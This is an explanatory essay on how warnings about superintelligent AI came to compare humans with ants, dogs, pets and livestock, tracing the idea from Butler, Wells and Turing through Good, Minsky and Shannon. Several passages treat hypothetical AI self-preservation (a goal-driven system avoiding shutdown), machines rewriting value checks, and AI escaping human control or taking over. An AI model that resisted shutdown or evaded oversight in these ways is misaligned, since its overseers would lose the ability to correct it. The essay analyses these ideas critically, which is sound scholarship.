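# How warnings about superintelligent AI came to compare humans with animals

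## What the animal comparison claims

The animal comparison is a common way to explain why highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) might be dangerous. People who use it claim that humans would be to such an AI what some animal is to humans today. The idea is older than the electronic computer, and people have used ants, gorillas, chickens, dogs and cattle, among others, as the animal. The choice matters because humans have affected these animals in very different ways.

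Speakers who compare people to ants at a dam site mean that an AI could destroy people without any ill will, because they were in the way of something it was doing. The crew building the dam doesn't dislike ants, but the ants drown because they live where the water will go. The physicist Stephen Hawking used this image in an online question session, according to CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015).

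A pet dog eats well, sleeps indoors and has an owner who is fond of it, but it has almost no say over where it lives, whether it breeds or when a vet ends its life. In StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, Musk told the host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, that people would be like a pet Labrador to a superintelligent machine "if we're lucky". Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, used the same animal in 2015 to reassure people. Snyder reported in *Apple’s co-founder* (2015) that Wozniak expected robots to treat humans much as people treat dogs, hundreds of years from now, and thought this would turn out "really good for humans".

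Both comparisons assume the same gap in ability, but the ants and the dog meet opposite fates. So a listener who accepts that AI may one day outclass us still can't tell which fate to expect without asking what else the speaker is assuming.

In these warnings, *superintelligence* means an AI system that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to the wording of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition against a rush to build such systems. The petition lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment to human extinction. The definition covers what the system can do, not its feelings or motives, so predicting what it would do also requires an assumption about its goals.

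An *existential risk* is a risk of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. Human extinction is the obvious example, but it makes a poor definition. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must lie in going extinct too early. The comparison with dogs depends on the part of the definition about lost potential. If people lived comfortably as pets but could never again run their own affairs, humanity would not be extinct, but the outcome could still count as an existential catastrophe.

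### From source to target

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the basic form of an argument from analogy. A familiar case, the *source*, resembles the case the speaker wants to learn about, the *target*, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, and the speaker concludes that the target has the same feature or a similar one. In the animal comparison, the source is the relationship between humans and some animal, and the target is the relationship between a superintelligence and humans.

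The animal comparison is about a relation between two parties. In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner treats two situations as analogous when their parts are connected in the same way, whether or not the parts themselves are alike. In the anthill example, a much more capable party has a project, and the weaker party lives on ground the project needs. People who use the example are claiming that this arrangement could recur with humans as the weaker party, not that people resemble ants or that a computer resembles a construction crew. The objection that an AI has no boots to tread on us with addresses the parts but not the relation.

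Some differences do matter, though, and it is hard to tell which. A *disanalogy* is a difference between source and target that weakens the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tests for this that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966. She required the source's features to be causally related, so that the known similarities are relevant to the feature the speaker carries over to the target. She also held that an analogy fails once someone shows that the target lacks a feature essential to the source.

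The anthill analogy can be put through those tests. The ants die because the builders want the site and give no weight to the ants' survival. The builders' being mammals plays no part in this, so the analogy isn't weakened by the fact that an AI is not a mammal. A more relevant difference is that ants had no hand in making the builders, whereas humans would make a superintelligence and could try to make it care about them. If that attempt succeeded, the superintelligence would give weight to human survival, and the analogy would fail. Facts about ants can't show whether the attempt would succeed.

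An analogy can't be judged just by counting similarities and subtracting differences. The encyclopedia gives an example of why, from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" has among line segments: everything bears the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines do too, because these shared properties have nothing to do with flocking.

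No one has found an acceptable general rule for valid inference by analogy. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks the search is hopeless because each good analogy rests on particular facts about the target, which people have to investigate case by case. If Norton is right, the strength of the animal comparison comes from facts about AI, and people can use the comparison to decide which facts to look for.

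### Illustration and evidence

The analogy can serve as an *illustration*. Suppose a speaker already has an argument that a superintelligence would pursue goals that do not include human welfare, but her audience cannot imagine serious harm without hatred. She mentions builders who destroy an anthill without hating ants. The example helps the audience understand her claim without changing how probable it is. If construction firms turned out to carefully relocate every anthill they find, she could keep her argument and would only need a different example.

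Another speaker might expect trouble *because* of how humans have treated other species. He is using the animals as *evidence*, so he has more to defend. He has to address the differences between the two cases and account for the whole record, which includes house cats and nature reserves as well as extinctions.

Speakers rarely say which of these they are doing, and many warnings fall somewhere in between. Part of the trouble is that "plausible" can mean either that a claim has some degree of probability or that it deserves further investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these senses because it is hard to translate one into the other. Darwin's case for natural selection involved both. He wrote in 1860 that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants, together with what people knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made his hypothesis probable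 only "in some very slight degree". That was enough for him to investigate how many facts it would explain. Most animal comparisons about AI are also most charitably read as reasons to investigate, since they cannot supply a numerical probability.

Kenny Easwaran, reviewing Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people use them mostly in areas they do not yet understand well enough for anything better. Superintelligence is such an area, since nobody has built one. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin could propose a test of his analogy. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, guessed that it would share a thirteenth, an attraction to metal points, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." Testing an analogy about superintelligence would mean building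 one, which people who warn about it mostly hope nobody does yet.

A closer precedent may be the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid's argument in 1785 that other planets might well have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. Among later logicians, Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because Reid's conclusion was so modest, while John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets that any number of unknown differences might matter. Both considerations apply to superintelligence. The claim that it could go badly for us is modest, but we know very little about what superintelligence would be like. The claim that it *will* go badly for us is still open to Mill's objection, and is too strong for Stebbing's defence to apply.

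One of the textbook guidelines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that several analogies for the same conclusion make a stronger case than one. The comparisons with ants, gorillas and cattle don't support quite the same conclusion, though, and they offer less independent support than they seem to, because humans are the stronger party in all three. If a superintelligence differs from humans in some way that matters, that difference may well undermine all of them together.

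### Five claims and what each one needs

Speakers use animals to make roughly five claims, two of which already have well-known images. Hawking illustrated the gap in ability by suggesting that machines might come to exceed us by more than we exceed snails, in an answer reprinted in Quartz's *Stephen Hawking*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated loss of control with the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can stay in charge alongside machines more intelligent than they are. The last column of the table gives what has to be true of AI for each claim to hold, a condition that the comparison itself cannot establish.

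| Claim | Usual animal | What the speaker means | Premise about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in power | Snail, ant | AI could surpass us by as much as we surpass a very simple creature | Machine intelligence can go far beyond the human level, and intelligence of this kind gives power over the physical world |
| Loss of control | Gorilla, chimpanzee | Our future would depend on the AI's choices more than on our own | Humans could not reliably correct a more capable system or switch it off, even though they built it |
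| Indifference | Ant | AI could destroy us as a side effect, with no wish to harm us | The AI gives human interests no weight, and its projects use things that humans need |
| Incomprehension | Chimpanzee, ant | We could not follow what the AI was doing, or why | Some of its plans would lie beyond human understanding, even with a patient explanation |
| Being kept or used | Dog, cattle, chicken | We would survive, on terms set by the AI | The AI has some reason to want living humans around, and control over how they live |

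The gap in power becomes a warning only when the speaker adds one of the other premises. Humans are far more powerful than earthworms, for example, and mostly leave them alone. A critic can therefore accept the whole claim about power and still dispute the premise added to it.

People keep animals because they care about them or have a use for them. A dog owner cares about the dog. A cattle farmer may not care about the herd for its own sake, but he needs it alive until he sells it. The dam builders are indifferent to the ants and have no use for them. Someone who warns that an AI would treat us like ants, and then that it would treat us like pets, has made two forecasts that the same AI could not fulfil towards the same people at once. The speaker can reasonably offer them as alternatives, but they are inconsistent as a single prediction.

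The claim that humans would be unable to understand a superintelligent AI is hard to illustrate directly, because no speaker can give an example of a thought that humans cannot follow. Speakers have to use a chimpanzee's inability to follow human thought instead, but that comparison is hard to use as evidence for the claim.

### Two theses about goals

Most of the premises in the table concern what an AI would want or do, which the definition of superintelligence doesn't cover. Many later warnings fill this gap with two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and argued for in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals.

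The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating the decimals of pi.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. The pi calculator would have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it did not value its own existence, because it could not calculate digits once switched off.

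Together, the two theses amount to the indifference warning without the comparison to ants. The orthogonality thesis allows for a very capable system that gives human interests no weight. Instrumental convergence explains why such a system might want the land people live on, whatever its final goal. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. A speaker who cannot defend this reasoning is relying on the anthill as evidence, not just using it as an illustration.

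Bostrom states several limits to these theses. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a dangerous one, and he allows that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare. In 2012 he thought one that calculates pi would probably be technically easier to build. That was before companies began training large AI systems on enormous quantities of human writing, and it is less obvious now which kind of goal is easier to produce. Convergence has exceptions too. An agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily may find it not worth the effort, and one facing rivals of similar strength has to weigh strategic considerations that Bostrom said nobody fully understood.

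Even with these limits, the orthogonality thesis undermines the reasoning behind Wozniak's contented dog. According to Snyder, Wozniak stopped fearing the machines because he thought they would be so smart that they would know they had to preserve nature, including humans. He was inferring the machines' goals from their intelligence, which the thesis rules out. A machine could understand ecology perfectly and not have the goal of preserving nature. Wozniak may still be right about the outcome, but he would need another reason to expect it, such as that the machines' builders had managed to give them that goal.

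## Butler, Wells and Turing: horses, ants, pigs and rats, 1863–1951

A century and a half before Wozniak, Samuel Butler also expected machines to treat people as well as we treat pet dogs, but his reason was that he thought the machines would need us. Butler was a Cambridge graduate in his twenties who had gone to New Zealand to farm sheep, and he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter to the editor, *Darwin among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius".

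### Horses and dogs

Butler begins with how fast machines have developed. He compares the lever, which he takes to be the ancestor of all machines, with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He observes that animals and plants have developed more slowly.

He then describes machines as a new kingdom of nature, following the mineral, vegetable and animal ones. Machines have ancestors and can go extinct. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and clocks might die out if everyone switched to watches. Machines are selected by their usefulness to people, as animals are by natural selection.

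Butler then asks what sort of creature will rule the earth after us. People give machines more power every day, and more ability to regulate themselves, as the governor on a steam engine does by keeping its speed steady. Butler expects self-regulation to do for machines what intellect has done for humans. This is not quite superintelligence, because he never says that machines will out-think us at every task, and part of their superiority is moral. They will feel no jealousy, greed or ambition. Meanwhile, more people spend their lives tending them. Eventually, Butler writes, man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

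Butler expects people to live comfortably under the machines. People are kind to their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep, he says, and depend on them. Machines would likewise depend on people to build new machines, supply their fuel, repair them and recycle the worn-out ones. He imagines that every animal in Great Britain except man dies and all foreign trade stops. A terrible number of people would die too, he argues, and machines would be at least as badly off without people.

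Butler adds that the machines could not kill and eat us as we do sheep. We would therefore be spared the worst thing that happens to farm animals. He doesn't rely on this difference much, though, since he also claims that our eating meat has made the lower animals happier on the whole.

Butler's argument is better than Wozniak's in one respect, because it doesn't assume that intelligence brings kindness. Butler infers how the machines would treat us from what they would need, and a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to keep humans alive if only they could repair it.

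But machines could need mechanics without having a reason to be kind to each one, just as a farmer depends on his flock but not on any particular sheep. Butler knew this from his work. In a dialogue about Darwin, printed in *The Press* six months earlier and collected in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), one speaker says that careful culling improves a flock. Butler's statement in the letter that domesticated man will "improve" might therefore suggest culling to a reader who keeps sheep.

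The other difficulty is that this protection could end. Butler concedes that the machines will depend on people only until they can reproduce without human help. He thinks that day is remote, and jokes that there is nothing people would like more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". But he also notes that machinery already helps to make machinery, and that people have an interest in taking this further. So on his own account, people are working to end the dependence that is their only guarantee of good treatment. Horses later lost a similar protection when tractors and motor vehicles could do their work, and people kept far fewer of them.

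### War on the machines

At the end of the letter Butler abruptly calls for "war to the death" against the machines. He wants people to destroy every one of them and return to the primeval condition of the race. Two paragraphs earlier, he predicted that we would live better under the machines than we do now, so his call for war makes sense only if he objects to servitude itself, however pleasant. In terms of the table in the previous section, he has moved from the claim about being kept to the claim about losing control.

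Butler also anticipates the objection that destroying the machines is impossible, and replies that if so, people are already slaves. This treats depending on something as being ruled by it. People could not give up wheat either, but few would say that wheat rules them. Butler doesn't try to show that machines have aims of their own that prevail over ours, which he would need to do to show that they rule us.

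It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant the letter, much of which is plainly comic. He calls the watch a "little animal", regrets that he lacks the learning to sort machines into genera and species, and offers the whole subject as a gift to the members of the Philosophical Society. Two years later *The Press* published his "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night's study"), which opens with its writer taking a late glass of hot whisky, though Butler told a friend he had written it while drinking tea. In it he says that "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, was mistaken to "animalise" machines. He now proposed that machines are extra limbs of the human body, so that a man with an umbrella and a railway ticket is simply a better-equipped organism.

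Scholars have disagreed about whether Butler meant the letter to support Darwin or to criticise him, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve. Butler reworked the letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a preface to the second edition, he denies any wish to laugh at Darwin and professes "the most profound admiration" for him. He calls the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hints that he was aiming at another book, which he declines to name.

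Butler, who first compared humans under machines with horses and dogs, described his developed version of the argument as a specimen of bad reasoning by analogy. Some of its steps may still be sound. The point about mutual dependence can be judged without knowing whether he was serious, and it holds for as long as the dependence does. But a writer who cites him as an early prophet of machine takeover should mention that he took both sides within two years and made fun of both.

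### The dishonourable future in *Erewhon*

In Butler's *Erewhon*, a traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. He reads the treatise that persuaded them, "The Book of the Machines", which takes up three chapters.

Butler reuses the passage about horses and dogs almost word for word in the novel, but he changes who believes it. In the letter it was Cellarius's own forecast, whereas the treatise's author attributes it to other people and despises them for it, complaining that many seem ready to accept "so dishonourable a future". He gives their reasons fairly: we are good to our domestic animals, the machines will depend on us, and they won't eat us. He doesn't really dispute that people would be comfortable, but he is alarmed that they would agree to it, one step at a time, in return for better food and clothing at lower prices.

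Domestication has thus become a warning. The forecast hardly changes, but the speaker gives more weight to running one's own life. A reader of the treatise who cared only about comfort could look forward to the machines' rule.

Butler also makes the human position less secure. In *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's author asks whether man might become "a sort of parasite upon the machines", and then "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid". Ants look after aphids and stroke them to get a sweet liquid, so an aphid can be useful to its keepers, much as a horse is. A parasite, however, gives its host nothing, and the host would be better off without it. If people came to need the machines far more than the machines needed them, the argument for kind treatment would no longer work. Butler is joking, and doesn't say which he thinks we would be.

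*Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes the treatise's complaint that machines also prey on people, having exploited man's "grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". People pay to make machines breed better, and each improvement makes the next worth paying for.

The treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* proposes a more moderate remedy than the letter. It suggests that it may be safer to "nip the mischief in the bud" by forbidding further progress, while keeping the older machines, which people can manage. After long wrangling over whether to spare a kind of mangle popular with washerwomen, the Erewhonians decide to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. The passage is very funny, but it makes a serious point about regulation. Anyone who wants to stop a technology at a safe level has to say where that level is, and people who use the affected machines may disagree.

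The treatise meets only one serious reply, which is that machines are part of the human body. Butler recalled in the preface to the 1901 edition that he took this idea from his 1865 article. On that view, there is no second species to domesticate humans, so the comparison with horses does not apply. This objection is more basic than any argument about whether the masters would be kind, and it depends on whether machines ever have aims apart from those of their owners. The reply's writer still sees a serious danger that machines will even out the differences between strong and weak people, so that selection no longer keeps human bodies fit. The body might then become rudimentary, like the useless parts Butler had found on machines in 1863.

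### Wells's Martians

In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), the stronger party is alien and has aims of its own. Martians invade England with heat rays and walking fighting machines. The machines are only vehicles, so the novel is not about artificial minds, but Wells compares humans with animals more often and more harshly than Butler does.

The novel opens with the Martians studying humanity from a distance, as a man with a microscope might study the creatures in a drop of water. The narrator says that their minds are to ours as ours are to those of "the beasts that perish". He then warns readers not to judge the invaders too harshly, given what humans have done to the bison and the dodo, and what European colonists did to the Tasmanians.

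Wells wrote of the Tasmanians as an "inferior race" that settlers had entirely wiped out within fifty years, a common but false belief in his day. Colonists killed or drove out most Aboriginal Tasmanians, and disease killed many more, but their descendants live in Tasmania today. Unlike the dodo, the Tasmanians belonged to the same species as the colonists, and the two groups were separated by weapons, numbers and disease. This matters for the analogy because it means Wells's list includes a case in which one group devastated another without any gap in intelligence between them.

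The narrator brings up this record to make a moral point, asking what right humans have to complain. He already knows what the Martians did, so he doesn't need the record as evidence of how a stronger species would behave.

Wells uses the dodo again to mock complacency. On the first evening of the invasion, the narrator reassures his wife over dinner that the Martians can hardly move in Earth's gravity. Looking back, he compares himself to a respectable dodo on Mauritius that hears of hungry sailors landing and plans to peck them to death tomorrow. The dodo represents someone who misjudges a danger because nothing like it has happened before.

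The artilleryman makes the best-known comparison when the narrator meets him again on Putney Hill, with the fighting nearly over. He says it was never a war, any more than there is war between men and ants. Ants, he says, build cities and have their own wars and revolutions until men want them out of the way. He starts to qualify the comparison, and the narrator adds, "We're eatable ants," because the Martians live on human blood.

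He expects the Martians to start catching people methodically and keeping them in roomy cages, with good food and careful breeding. He thinks they will make pets of some and teach them tricks, and train others to hunt the humans still at large. Most of the pet and livestock images that speakers have applied to AI since 2015 already appear in this conversation. Butler had imagined people living comfortably under machines, and thought it good news that machines couldn't eat them. Wells shows how that picture changes when the masters can.

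Wells gives these forecasts to an unreliable man. The artilleryman plans for free humans to live in the drains and fight back, but he has dug very little of his tunnel and soon stops for champagne and cards. His forecasts also turn out to be wrong, because Earth's bacteria kill the Martians, who have no resistance to them. The first page compared humans to the tiny creatures in a drop of water, and such creatures end up defeating the most intelligent beings in the book. This ending is a lucky escape and not much of an argument, but it shows that ranking creatures by intelligence doesn't determine which of them survive.

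### Turing's pig and rat

Working computers existed by the time Alan Turing took up the subject on the radio. The BBC's highbrow station, the Third Programme, broadcast his *Can digital computers think?* (1951) on 15 May. Jones (2004) reports in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that the station's average programme drew about 90,000 listeners in 1949. Turing's talk was the third of five by British computing pioneers. In the first, the physicist Douglas Hartree had told listeners that a computer follows its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing defended the opposite view, that it was not altogether unreasonable to call computers brains.

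Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than humans do. Even if people could keep it subservient by cutting the electricity when necessary, he expected humans as a species to "feel greatly humbled". He saw a similar threat and humiliation in the possibility that "the pig or the rat" might overtake us.

Turing's pig stands for the machine that might overtake us, whereas the animals in Butler and Wells stand for humanity. He used the pig to explain why people don't worry about being overtaken. Hardly anyone would deny that pigs could in theory become cleverer than humans, but people have lived beside pigs for so long without seeing much change that they assume it would take millions of years. Turing thought that if machines overtook us at all, they would almost certainly do so within a thousand years. Like Butler with his steamship, he was comparing rates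 of change, so we can't infer from his comparison how a superior mind would treat an inferior one.

The harm Turing describes is to our pride. In his example, people still control the power supply, so they have lost only the belief that they are the cleverest creatures. He had discussed this fear the year before in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", where he called it the "heads in the sand" objection. He wrote that people like to think man is superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals are especially prone to this because they value thinking so highly. He didn't think the objection needed refuting, and suggested consolation instead.

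Turing's choice of the pig and the rat is certainly funny, but his claim about timing looks sincere. Right after the joke, he estimates the timescale and says that the danger "can give us anxiety". Some readers still take the joke as pure mockery. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* presents it as a dry reply to alarmed newspapers. A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2018) argues that Turing signalled his irony by citing Butler's satirical *Erewhon*. But that citation comes from a different talk of about the same date, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", so it can't have signalled anything to people listening to the talk with the joke.

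The other talk also shows that he worried about more than pride. He said there that machines would be able to sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, though he didn't say what they would do with it.

Turing's broadcast raised the possibility that machines would surpass the human species. Jones found only one review of it, by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*, a BBC weekly. Armstrong said that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused the word "think", not because it frightened him.

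### Indifference before 1951

None of these writers argues that machines would destroy us through indifference while pursuing some other goal. Butler's machines need people, and his complaint is about servitude. Turing came close to one part of the argument when he said that we can give a machine orders without knowing "what the consequences of these orders are going to be". He used this to show that a machine might do something original, though it could also be the start of a warning about goals that go wrong.

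In a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), which *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes alongside Butler's work, George Eliot's narrator imagines machines that can repair and reproduce themselves. Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. The machines put first labourers and then intellectuals out of work, and humanity fades out "like the flame of a candle in the sunlight". They are unconscious, so humanity dies out without any malice on their part. But people dwindle because they have become redundant and feeble, not because machines pursuing their own project take what people need.

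Two comparisons in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) together come very close to the modern image of the anthill at the dam site. After two weeks trapped in a ruined house, the narrator climbs out to find the landscape transformed. He feels like a rabbit that returns to its burrow and finds workmen, who have nothing against it, digging the foundations of a house. Another character, the artilleryman, compares people to ants, which live undisturbed until men want them out of the way.

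The Martians themselves don't fit the image so well. They want the Earth because their own planet is cooling, which is the kind of goal the indifference argument requires, but they also hunt people for their blood, so they aren't indifferent to humans. More importantly, nobody on Earth made them, so Wells never had to ask whether they could have been given different goals, which is the first thing to ask about a machine.

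## From Good's docile machine to Vinge's rabbits, 1959–2000

In 1959 the British statistician I. J. Good considered what goals people should give to machines cleverer than themselves. He had discussed intelligent machines with Alan Turing when they worked together at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good predicted that people would one day have a machine design a better machine, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He wrote that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

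There are no animals in that passage, but other people who discussed such machines over the next few decades brought them in, mostly in jokes and asides. By 1993, animals had become part of an argument that people could not control the kind of machine Good described at all.

### Good's argument in steps

Good gave a fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, which is almost the same as a superintelligence. His argument has four steps:

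1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than any person.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine can design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and said it would leave human intelligence far behind.

The reasoning behind step 3 is presumably that people designed the first machine, and the machine is a better designer than they are. But designing computers takes a large profession, and a machine that surpasses any one person might not surpass thousands of engineers working together.

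Step 4 needs another premise, about the size of the improvements. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of ability, the second adds 5, the third 2.5, and so on. The machines keep getting better forever, but the total gain never reaches 20 units. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink this quickly, and we can't tell from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine whether they would.

Some people doubted that anyone would bother with step 1. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. In a reply that Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good said that if people could build a machine of ordinary ability, they could probably have ultraintelligence for double the cost. Good thought it more probable than not that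 someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Three years earlier, in a chapter on the social effects of AI, Good (1962) had written that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, even if it could design one. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

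Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes that people who quote this sentence often leave out this condition.

People often describe horses and cattle as "docile." In that sense, Good's machine is the domestic animal and humanity its keeper, the reverse of what Samuel Butler had imagined. Good may not have been thinking of animals, since people also call children docile. Either way, he was asking more of the machine than anyone asks of a horse, because the machine would have to tell people how to control it. Barrat takes Good to mean that people would not know how to do so unless the machine told them. But they would then have to decide whether to trust its advice, and a machine trying to escape could offer advice too. Good's proviso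 therefore assumes that the builders have already solved most of the problem of control.

### Good's lemmings

The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good seems to have changed his mind in old age. In 1998 a professional society for computer scientists and engineers gave him an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it in the third person, and nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After his death his friend and former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat, a documentary filmmaker.

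Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over. Writing about himself in the third person, he added, "He thinks we are lemmings." The remark is known only through Barrat, but he was quoting a written document, so it is more reliable than a friend's memory of what Good said.

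Most of the animals in this history illustrate how a superintelligence would see us, but Good used lemmings to describe how people behave while they are building one. In the legend, which is false, lemmings follow one another over a cliff. The image doesn't fit his own explanation very well. The lemmings of the legend don't notice the cliff, whereas a government in an arms race may see the danger clearly and carry on because it expects its rivals to. Besides a warning, such governments would need an agreement that each could trust the others to keep.

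Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, so the note was less of a reversal than Barrat suggests. But by 1998, Good seems to have lost his hope that people would manage to keep control.

### Clarke's "other animals" and Minsky's pets

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was one of those who quoted Good's line about the last invention without the proviso, in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968). In the same article, he quoted Good as saying that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire. Good had added that people had played with fire before, and it had "helped keep the other animals at bay". Clarke replied that once the machine arrives, "we may be the 'other animals'", and told readers to look at what had happened to those animals.

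Clarke's joke has a serious point. Fire protected the people who controlled it, and Good assumed that humans would still be in control. But Clarke didn't develop this into an argument, and the future he described is fairly pleasant. Most of the land has gone back to wilderness, and man is once more "a fairly rare animal", probably a nomadic one. The machines live in the deep sea or in orbit and seldom trouble anyone. Clarke modelled this arrangement on the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper within a larger society while rejecting most of its technology. But the Amish are as intelligent as their neighbours and have the same legal rights, so their success is little guide to how a much weaker species would fare.

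Two years later *Life* magazine printed what is probably the best-known remark about AI keeping people as pets. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp, push it against a platform and roll up it to knock off a block. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Darrach that if computers took control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, adding, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

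People usually repeat only the last sentence, which sounds like a quip. In Darrach's article it comes at the end of an argument about control. In that argument, governments and companies will hand more and more decisions to computers, even on the economy and defence, because computers make them faster and better. Programmers could tell a computer to check each important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer that can write its own programs could write one that overrides the check, even without malice. Darrach then asks why people couldn't just unplug it. Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy is like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians, whom he put only about three years behind in AI, would then have the Americans at their mercy.

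Minsky's argument resembles Butler's worry about dependence, but Butler expected people to be treated well because the machines would need them. Minsky's computers don't need people, and he gives no reason why they would keep people as pets. He could only appeal to luck, as Elon Musk later did when he compared people to a pet Labrador.

The quotation is fairly secure. *Life* printed it in November 1970, once in the text and again in large type, when Minsky was alive and could have objected. But Darrach is the only witness to the exact words, and he was not a careful reporter. He calls Turing "Ronald", and says he got gooseflesh when he realised the robot was thinking the same thing he was. He also quotes Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Many of the other researchers Darrach checked this with thought it somewhat wishful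 and asked for fifteen years.

Minsky had expressed the same worry before. Clarke's 1968 article quotes him wondering whether people could keep some sort of control over the machines, "assuming that we would want to". So the concern was his, whoever chose the wording in *Life*. It is harder to know how firmly he held it. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (2026), the journalist John Horgan recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised him to ignore anything that Minsky wouldn't say three times.

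The context of Minsky's remark has changed as people have retold it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow begins *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) by saying that Minsky gave this reply when asked about humanity's future relationship with computers. Darrach's article in *Life* contains no such question. There, Minsky was talking about what might happen if computers that ran the economy or the nuclear defences escaped human control, which is a narrower claim.

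### Shannon's dogs

The other famous quotation comparing humans to pets comes from Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon said he visualised a time when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and he said separately that he was rooting for the machines. The usual version of the quotation combines the two remarks.

*Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987) is an interview for the magazine *Omni*. Liversidge asked whether Shannon found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. "I am rooting for machines," Shannon answered, and said he had always been on their side. His wife Betty remarked that some people got very angry when he said that. Later, Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and could visualise a future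 in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

Shannon's first answer is about chess and his second is about friendship, and neither is a warning. A man and his dog are a natural example of a friendship in which one party is much cleverer than the other. Joined, the two answers suggest that Shannon was looking forward to humanity's defeat.

The joined version was circulating within days of Shannon's death in February 2001. Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, passed it on to a mailing list in a friend's words. *Omni* had printed the interview in a slightly different form from Liversidge's later text, so the magazine may have joined the sentences. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* still joins them, and its headline calls the result a warning about superintelligent AI.

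Horgan visited Shannon in 1989 and asked him about machines too. According to *My Meeting With Claude Shannon, Father of the Information Age*, Shannon thought it plausible that machines would be "beyond humans" in a few decades. But Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which draws on the same visit, reports that he doubted they "would take over". He evidently thought that machines could surpass people without ruling them, which matters for interpreting his comparison with dogs.

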